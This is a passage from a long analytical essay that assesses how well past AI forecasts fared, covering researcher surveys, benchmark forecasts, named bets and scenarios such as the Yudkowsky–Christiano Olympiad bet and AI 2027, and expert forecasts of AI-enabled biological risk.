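A rational forecaster can't expect her probability to rise or fall on average. Suppose she gives a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and thinks next year's news is equally likely to be good or bad for rapid progress. Good news would move her to 50% and bad news to 10%, which average to her current 30%. If the average were 40%, she would already have reason to say 40%. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Forecasters who repeatedly revise in the same direction therefore probably started too low or too high.

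Comparing dates across surveys requires accounting for the time that passes between them. Suppose a researcher in 2016 thought that human-level AI had a 1.5% chance of arriving in any year. He would have given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, 46 years away. If he learned nothing in the next eight years except that it hadn't arrived, his 50% date would still be 46 years away, in 2070. So someone with no other news should have moved the date later, but the researchers moved it 19 years earlier.

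Even so, this is weak evidence. The combined date moved earlier three times in a row, by two, twelve and five years. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, three earlier moves in a row would happen one time in eight. Revisions of this size are also quite normal for a rational forecaster who starts far from certainty. Suppose the researchers of 2016 gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2042. A rational forecaster who starts at 30% will reach 50% in up to 60% of cases, because the event then happens in half of those cases, which accounts for the full 30%. Moving from 30% to 50% in eight years therefore needn't mean that the starting figure was a mistake.

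The surveys also questioned different people each time, and the rule about revisions applies only to one person or to a group that stays the same. The first survey drew on two conferences and the latest on six conferences and journals, and many of the 2023 authors were probably students or not yet in the field in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) partly avoids this problem. It reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences, in which its team contacted people who had answered in 2016. The 2019 respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, which suggests that the shift began before ChatGPT. LEAP should allow a cleaner test because it questions its panel in repeated waves. Its superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028 and its experts by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and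 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The largest shift came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecast date for AI doing every task moved about 12 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. A change in the sample could explain some of this, but probably not all of it. The median answers, which don't depend on curve-fitting, also moved earlier. Among respondents who named a year, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI went from 2056 in the 2016 survey (40 years away) to 2043 in the 2023 survey (20 years away).

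The researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 probably expected progress that was too slow. The earlier dates given in 2023 don't prove this, because they only show that opinion changed. If researchers overreacted to ChatGPT, the 2023 dates may be worse than the 2016 ones, and nobody will know until much more time has passed. The only questions in the series that have resolved, on 32 narrow tasks, did so roughly on time. Researchers may have been right about the average pace across AI but wrong about which abilities would come first. If they then decided that language mattered most for human-level AI, they would have moved their dates earlier even though their near-term forecasts had been sound.

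Better evidence should be available by 2028, when several of the survey forecasts can be checked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by then AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help.

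### The AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

Around the time of AI Impacts' fourth survey, the AI Digest asked its readers and followers where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland, one of the Hypermind forecasters, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities then surge. Much of the survey tracks whether the world is moving towards such a scenario.

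About 73% of the respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. People with these views have usually accepted a chain of arguments about AI, so this group represents argument-driven forecasters better than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys do.

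Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code earns 0 and human experts earn 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems in Python. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

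| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Two benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record around the time the survey opened.

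The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. It was too low by 13 points on OSWorld and by 20 on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, before a correction raised it. These forecasts were very good compared with the Hypermind forecasters' first year, when the MATH result was four times their forecast. A forecaster who expected no change would have missed by 47 points on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld.

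Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that respondents intended. This is limited evidence of good calibration because the five results aren't independent. Also, only 127 to 149 people per benchmark gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful respondents.

Some of the results are less certain than the table suggests. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable.

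The other questions concerned risks and effects outside the laboratory. Four of them used OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, in which the company rates each kind of danger from its models as low, medium, high or critical. The forecast for each of these four is the median probability that the rating would rise.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk rises to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
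| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk rises to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises to high | Medium | 40% | None, as OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

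The three median probabilities that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. Three questions are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and all three depend on OpenAI's judgement of its own models. But the forecasters clearly did better on benchmarks than on anything else. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the result.

### Which reasons led to good forecasts

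A few dozen respondents explained their benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI's summary of these explanations is one of the few records that include both the reasoning and the result.

Trend extrapolation did best on RE-Bench. Respondents who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that contained the result of 1.13, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. Those who forecast 1.2 or more argued that companies would train hard for such tasks, that the new "reasoning" models were well suited to them, and that quick feedback would speed up progress. Some of them forecast more than 1.82, the average of the highest possible scores on the seven tasks, apparently without checking whether such a score was possible. Respondents with the lowest forecasts gave hardly any reasons.

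Some respondents neglected the trend in past scores when forecasting results on Cybench, and a number of these remarked only that the benchmark looked hard. Others argued that companies would be reluctant to report a high score because it would suggest that a model could carry out real cyberattacks, but companies did report high scores.

On SWE-bench Verified, both kinds of reasoning made the forecast too high. Respondents argued that coding suits reasoning models and that companies compete hard on this benchmark, since Anthropic often lists it first when it announces a model. They also cited a base rate, that scores on other benchmarks usually rise quickly from about 70% towards their ceiling. Epoch AI thinks these points were broadly right and is puzzled that the record stopped near 81%.

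OSWorld is the clearest case in which an argument helped. People who saw its tasks as engineering problems that more time and effort would solve made higher forecasts than people who thought the tasks required models to interpret images of a screen, a known weakness. Models turned out to be able to do much of the work without the graphical interface, though few forecasters probably knew that at the time.

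The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 appeared and about 10% above it afterwards. Martingale reasoning treats repeated upward revisions as a sign that forecasts are still too low, so a forecaster who saw only this revision might have concluded that the new figure was too low as well, and would have been wrong. Epoch AI's writer made that mistake. In May 2025 he expected the record to pass 50% clearly and thought 75% reasonable, partly because three-quarters of the problems were of undergraduate or graduate difficulty. He later concluded that those levels don't separate what AI systems can solve from what they can't, and that he had given o3's result too much weight. OpenAI had also measured o3's starting score itself, whereas Epoch AI's best measurement of the same model was 18.7%.

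Outside the benchmarks, extrapolation failed badly on revenue. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, with OpenAI's part dating from August 2024, but even from the correct total of about $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion. A misunderstanding of "annualised" revenue (the current rate of income scaled up to a full year) probably wasn't the main cause either, since nine of the 33 written explanations used the term correctly and only two were clearly about the whole year's income. A base-rate-driven forecaster who looked at other companies with billions in revenue would almost certainly have forecast less than the respondents did.

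The opposite happened with public concern. A few respondents forecast more than 5%, arguing that job losses and worries about AI safety would alarm voters. Assuming no change would have been much closer than the median forecast of 2%. Many respondents also argued that AI models would struggle to invent truly new biological threats, which seems to have been right. But OpenAI's high rating for biological risk also covered models that give meaningful help to people with basic training, and respondents underestimated this part, as superforecasters and biologists did in a separate study.

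Arguments for and against rapid progress therefore misled respondents on several questions and helped on about one. Extrapolation worked well for benchmarks that already had a series of scores, and badly for revenue. This evidence is only suggestive, because Epoch AI's writer read the explanations after he knew the results, and most respondents gave none. Still, the median forecasts seem to be based more on recent trends than on the arguments that led respondents to expect human-level AI so soon.

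### Short timelines, long timelines and who chose to answer

Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. The first group's average score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

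The comparison covers a narrow range of timelines. Since 90% of all respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, most of the "long" group had timelines that the average AI researcher would call short. Timeline length also doesn't show how someone reasons. People with short timelines did tend to forecast higher scores, but some people have long timelines because they think high benchmark scores are weak evidence of the ability to do real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree mainly about what benchmarks measure. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades. Two people who disagree in this way could forecast the same FrontierMath score for 2025 but differ by twenty years on when human-level AI will arrive, and no benchmark result would show which of them was right.

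Self-selection matters more here than in AI Impacts' surveys, because the respondents already followed an AI newsletter or its posts and chose to spend time on forecasting. Some were exceptional, including Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and came third, and Peter Wildeford, a well-known forecaster who came fourteenth. While 380 people forecast RE-Bench, only 317 forecast revenue, and those who stopped may have been less interested in economic questions or less confident about them.

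The two surveys also show how much the answer depends on who is asked. They used the same definition of human-level AI at about the same time, but half of the AI Digest's respondents expected it by a date twelve years before the researchers' 50% date. This figure is rough because the surveys combined answers differently. The gap is as large as the shift between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a moderate change in who answered could have produced a good part of that shift.

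No group of superforecasters or AI researchers answered the AI Digest's questions, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse than the people who did. Epoch AI thought the respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else, and the results in 2025 favored optimists. Even their forecasts were too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only barely on two of those, and too low by almost half on revenue. One year of results isn't enough to show whether they were skilled or their optimism happened to suit that year. The AI Digest has since opened a 2026 edition, and a year of slower progress than the trend implied would be a harder test for these forecasters than 2025 was.

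## Public predictions and bets by named forecasters

Unlike most survey respondents, people who publish forecasts under their own names usually explain their numbers, so readers can see what sort of reasoning led to a success or a failure. However, few of these forecasts have clear answers, and people tend to remember the ones that were spectacularly right or wrong.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, struggled to find a question about AI that they disagreed on and that would resolve within a few years. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought Christiano would consider more likely than he did, such as the world economy doubling within four years, but those questions could take decades to resolve.

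Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in early 2022. They were forecasting whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI system built before the contest could win a gold medal under its time limits. Christiano had written "Maybe I'll go 8%", while Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, and when he didn't, Christiano treated his forecast as 16%.

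After the gold-level results of July 2025, Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Yudkowsky had given this outcome a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so the Bayes factor is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, which Christiano called one "bit" of credit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now be 67% confident in Yudkowsky. If no system had reached gold, the factor in Christiano's favour would have been 0.92 divided by 0.84, or about 1.1.

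Even that is probably too much. Christiano first wrote that observers should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after such a result. He then moved the remark to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead of 2, which would move an even split to only 51%.

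Both men also thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano's forecast of 8%, close to that of the XPT's experts, has a Brier score of 0.85, and Yudkowsky's has a score of 0.71. Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, did better than either. One reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40% soon after the market opened, and even 40% is 2.5 times the probability Yudkowsky gave. An early price can reflect only a few traders, though.

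Yudkowsky and Christiano based their bet on a public challenge that required developers to release the system openly before the contest began. Yudkowsky objected that this requirement was an obstacle unrelated to what AI could do, and Christiano's summary of the bet left it out. OpenAI's winning system was an unreleased experimental model, so Yudkowsky would have lost if the bet had kept the requirement.

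Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem on the exam, and Yudkowsky never bet against that forecast. The systems that reached gold in 2025 all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. A year later, after the bet had ended, several systems scored full marks.

Christiano's study of past Olympiad papers was the closest thing to a base rate in the discussion. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that he had put the probability below 4% before he looked at the problems and medal thresholds. He raised it to 8% because some years' papers happen to suit machines, contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and four contests meant four chances of an easy paper.

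Commenters on the bet had mostly discussed specialised programs that could mechanically solve geometry and certain kinds of algebra problems. OpenAI succeeded instead with a general language model that worked without tools or the internet and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

The result is therefore weak evidence about which style of forecasting works better. Christiano wrote in advance that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. But he did commit to changing his views if he lost, saying that a gold medal would raise his probability of "transformative" AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds.

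### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is best known for scenarios, which describe year by year how he thinks AI will develop. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* as a blog post in 2021. It is a good example of argument-driven forecasting, because it follows a chain of causes into the future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that "he got it all right", then named three exceptions:

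- The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, and Kokotajlo had said mid-2024.
- AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022, and he had said 2025.
- The rise in AI-written propaganda that he expected did not happen.

The Diplomacy and propaganda errors fit the pattern Prieto suggested for Metaculus, of forecasters underestimating AI on well-defined tests and overestimating its effects on the world. Scott Alexander gave the verdict while introducing readers to Kokotajlo's next scenario, which he had co-written. The 2021 post is also hard to score because it told a story without giving probabilities, and nobody recorded what other well-informed people expected at the time, so there is no rival forecast to compare it with.

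That next scenario was *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. It contains far more numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its figures for 2025 with what happened. They gave each measure a "pace of progress", where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65.

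| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon for coding | A published curve | 0.66 of the pace, or 1.04 against a corrected curve |

The SWE-bench Verified score rose less than a fifth as much as in the scenario. The last row has two grades because the original graph contained an error. Progress was on time when measured against a typical curve from the model behind the scenario.

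The 65% also depends on how the graders, Lifland and Kokotajlo, combined the 15 predictions. Seven concerned computing power, so they averaged within categories first and then across them to keep one subject from dominating the result. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and chose the method that made them look worse, which counts in favour of their honesty but doesn't show that the method is right.

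The lowest grade was for how much AI tools speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and Lifland run, said it had overestimated the speedup in early 2025 because METR's trial, in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, had not yet come out. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. In a reply to a critic at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the category's 17% score therefore mostly reflects a changed view of the starting level, not slow growth. The grader also said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading and that company valuations were now about on track, so the 65% was already out of date.

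In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, including unreliable AI assistants that few people used and coding agents that companies adopted. They marked some of these as easy, such as a description of how companies train models that was already true when they wrote it. They had imagined one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was zero to two months. One reader called the prediction that companies would update models "frequently" too vague to grade. Another, commenting on the LessWrong copy, pointed out that nobody can yet grade the claims about whether the models share human goals.

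Whether a pace of 65% counts as a success depends on the forecast it is compared with. A forecast of no change would have been much worse. A forecast of two-thirds of the scenario's speed would have been almost exactly right, but no such forecast of the same 15 quantities exists. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the result to correct their own dates. At 65% of the speed, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they would push it somewhat later still because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

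The AI 2027 scenario was also not quite a forecast. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that detail makes a story useful but less likely to come true. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the biographical notes he and Kokotajlo published with the scenario. That is the kind of record that usually marks a superforecaster. He has used arguments, trends and base rates, so he doesn't fit neatly into either style, and his record can't be credited to any one of these methods.

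### Hinton on radiologists and Yudkowsky's early predictions

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a well-known failed prediction about AI and jobs. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He gave no probability, but he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He argued that a program can learn from far more scans than any doctor sees.

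The ten years end in 2026, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images. That narrower claim is harder to judge because it depends on the type of scan and on how researchers run the comparison. The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. It rested on the assumption that hospitals would soon stop needing them once software could read scans, but radiologists also do other work. A base-rate-driven forecaster who asked how often a medical specialty had disappeared within ten years of a new tool would have rejected the advice without knowing anything about neural networks.

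Yudkowsky's early predictions failed in a similar way. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) used six examples to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other thoughtful people who have spent a long time on the subject. The outcome is clear in two of the examples.

In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010" and would probably lead to human extinction. He had seen a graph that extended the trend in the smallest objects people could manipulate, which pointed to about 2035. He rejected that date because of recent laboratory results, such as probes that could position single atoms, so his argument put the arrival about 25 years earlier than the trend extrapolation did. The 2010 prediction was wrong,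 and it is too early to check the 2035 date.

In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also designed a programming language, Flare, and claimed it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

Garfinkel also regards Yudkowsky's position in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson as a probable failure. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing a program that then improved itself. Hanson thought that computing power and "content" (roughly, data) would matter more, and the last decade has fitted his view better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that Garfinkel calls a clear dead end, so neither side clearly won.

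The remaining examples are weaker evidence. Two concern arguments that Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky trusted too much, and the third is that Yudkowsky has not publicly taken the earlier misses into account. Garfinkel described all six examples as "cherry-picked" and gave about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something. After several hundred comments, he conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves. He also wished he had explained how he chose the examples, which came to mind after he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed a poor impression. He still thought that they showed Yudkowsky's bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

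In the main reply, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims. Ngo would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, answered that people who must decide how to spend money need the probabilities themselves.

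Ngo's warning about comparing records is a good one, because a person who never predicts anything can't be wrong. But it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's probabilities are accurate. Garfinkel sensibly separated the two questions when he said that a thinker can be unusually original without being unusually reliable. Garfinkel's case is still thin, with two clear misses from Yudkowsky's early twenties. Yudkowsky's 16% for the Olympiad result, which came three years after Garfinkel's critique, was an error in the other direction because it was too low.

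### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976 and co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuums, is the clearest example of a named base-rate-driven forecaster. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is the eighth review. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he settled seven more predictions before their dates.

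Brooks bases his predictions on how long technologies have usually taken. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* puts the time from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration at ten to twenty years. *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives the example of one of his own contributions from forty years ago, which took thirty years to start becoming practical. He is a domain expert who reasons from history, which is another reason not to treat experts as the argument-driven group.

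| Prediction from 2018 | His date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in five cities in 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of one major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something close, with remote human help |
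| Agreement on the "next big thing" in AI | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Large language models, 2023 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a package from van to hallway | No earlier than 2025 | None |
| Conversational agents with long-term context on sale | 2025 | Not achieved, in his judgement |

Brooks's record on deployment is much better than that of the people he was answering. He kept a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had reached their target dates by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. People on Twitter called his electric car prediction pessimistic in 2018, but it turned out to be far too optimistic.

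But most of his predictions are easy to get right, because "no earlier than 2028" is also correct if the event never happens. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table on cars has a deadline. He predicted a ban on human drivers in part of a major city by 2031, and now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of being wrong. Someone who predicted in 2018 that nothing on the list would happen this century would have nearly the same score so far. Brooks recognises this, and expects to mark his dates for people on Mars "not wrong" in the 2030s even though he now thinks they were wildly optimistic.

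He also decides what counts as fulfilling his predictions. When something he said would take longer seems to have happened, but people are secretly helping the machine, he calls it "hemming and hawing" and doesn't record a miss. His reason is fair, because companies had promised cars that drive themselves, and Waymo's cars ask remote staff for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests about dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. In the summer, however, he relaxed the rule for the fifty-city prediction and agreed to count services with remote operators. Under the relaxed rule, his prediction for 2032 would have been very nearly proven wrong in 2024. He wrote that the San Francisco service looked like what he had described, eight years early, and his remaining objection is that the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants.

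The fast deployment of SpaceX's Falcon 9 surprised Brooks most. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, growth of 38% a year. Slow adoption would also have been the wrong assumption for AI companies' revenue, which exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*. The historical pattern of slow adoption that Brooks cites seems to hold best for machines that must work among people in streets and homes.

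Brooks's record on capabilities is harder to assess. His AI predictions are mostly about robots, and he made none about mathematics, programming or exams, the subjects on which AI surprised the XPT's superforecasters. His tables therefore don't show whether he would have forecast benchmark scores well. His closest prediction was that the "next big thing" would come from work already published. That was correct, since the key paper on the design behind language models had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. As late as January 2023 he thought it might be a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. He has recently praised AI coding assistants as real progress in a narrow field.

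### Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026

A few forecasters now publish predictions with probabilities and grade all of them, which gets round some of these difficulties. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra chose five kinds of task, and for each she named one that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She graded them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026):

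| | Task at about 80% | Status in August | Task at about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
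| Designing games | Make a crude two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but this depends on whether two doubtful cases, the visual novel and the mathematics paper, count as successes. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly. Counting both doubtful cases gives four, a third ahead of schedule, while excluding them gives two, a third behind.

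She also had two AI models help with the grading, and their grades for the birthday party differed. She began the review because a run of new AI proofs made one of her predictions look too cautious, and reviews prompted by a surprise are more likely to find other surprises. She notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. On the other hand, people she respects had told her in January that she was probably too optimistic about AI, yet she seems to have been slightly too cautious.

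Cotra is better known for an earlier forecast of when AI would transform the world, based on how much computing power it would need. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's later review of that forecast. He found that she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she assumed that better methods would cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, when the figure was nearer 3. Over five years, those rates compound to reductions of about 4-fold and 240-fold.

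The estimate came mainly from one paper on AlexNet-level image recognition, an old task where researchers had already made the easy gains. Cotra had therefore used a measured past rate from a poor reference class in a forecast that otherwise relied on a long argument. According to Alexander, she had said she was least certain about this number. Her case shows that a detailed model can get most of its inputs right and still give the wrong answer.

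### How memorable predictions distort the record

Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, went through twelve predictions about 2025, half of them made in 2023 or 2024 and half in 2025 itself. Nine expected more than happened:

- Elon Musk had said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year".
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code, which Taylor judged false in the relevant sense six months later.
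- Aidan McLau, a commentator, had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, had the clearest success. He predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of the year. His reasons for doubt are specific to AI, so he is as much an argument-driven forecaster as Amodei. Taylor, by contrast, underestimated language models in one of her own predictions. In 2023, she thought they might solve a certain word puzzle but would probably still fail on a similar one that people find easy.

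Taylor points out that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. People who expect an ordinary year have little reason to say so, and few others would repeat their predictions. Her list therefore can't show that forecasters in general are too optimistic.

Hindsight also distorts which forecasts people remember. Suppose a hundred people each make three independent claims that each have a 20% chance of coming true. Any one person has a 0.8% chance of getting all three right, so the odds are slightly better than even that at least one will. That person will seem to have unusual foresight, and nobody will look up the others. The same selection explains why Hinton's remark about radiologists is famous while milder forecasts about medical AI are not. People read *What 2026 Looks Like* now because many of its predictions came true, although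 it made many more than three claims and luck alone is unlikely to explain so many successes.

Forecasters also choose which predictions to publish. Brooks says that in 2018 he nearly published a prediction of when Bitcoin, then at about $13,000, would fall to $200. He left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency. That was good judgement, and it also kept what would probably have been a bad miss off his public scorecard. Someone comparing his record with a less careful writer's would not see the prediction he discarded.

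Taylor's collection also includes forecasts for 2026 that she recorded in advance, which removes the distortion from hindsight but not the bias towards people who make bold claims. Musk predicted that a digital superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure", if not sooner, and Marcus predicted that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product".

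## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities and of harm

Few of the AI forecasts with known answers concern anything close to a catastrophe. The closest ones are about dangerous capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do in a test or for a person it is helping. The AI Digest's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, for example, covered only capability. For a catastrophe to happen, someone also has to misuse the system, or the system has to act harmfully by itself, and the attempt has to succeed and hurt a great many people. A forecaster can therefore be right about capability and badly wrong about harm, or the other way round.

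### A virology test that AI passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that it would take until after 2030 for AI to beat the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test by April 2025, only months after the participants had answered. The institute thinks AI can probably also give strong answers to long written questions about biological threats, another capability in the study.

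Both groups were therefore late by about five years or more. The experts were well qualified in biology. 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. But the answer depended on how fast language models were improving, and biologists have no obvious advantage over superforecasters there. Neither group is a good stand-in for argument-driven forecasters of AI.

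The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a test in early 2026 showed AI matching the top virologists. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Someone who gave both of the median expert's answers could have given that test result at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. That fits a group who thought AI was years away from matching the top virologists.

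By the experts' own account, o3's result should have raised the risk about fivefold, but later forecasts were no higher. Some time after August 2025, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a slightly broader version of the question, and the median was again 0.3%. The two samples differ, some of the later respondents may not have known about o3, and others may have decided that the test mattered less once AI had passed it.

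Safeguards could explain part of the difference. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, the experts put the epidemic risk at 1.25%. They put it at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Whatever the reason, the experts' conditional forecasts poorly predicted what forecasters believed once AI had met the condition.

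### Novices in a laboratory

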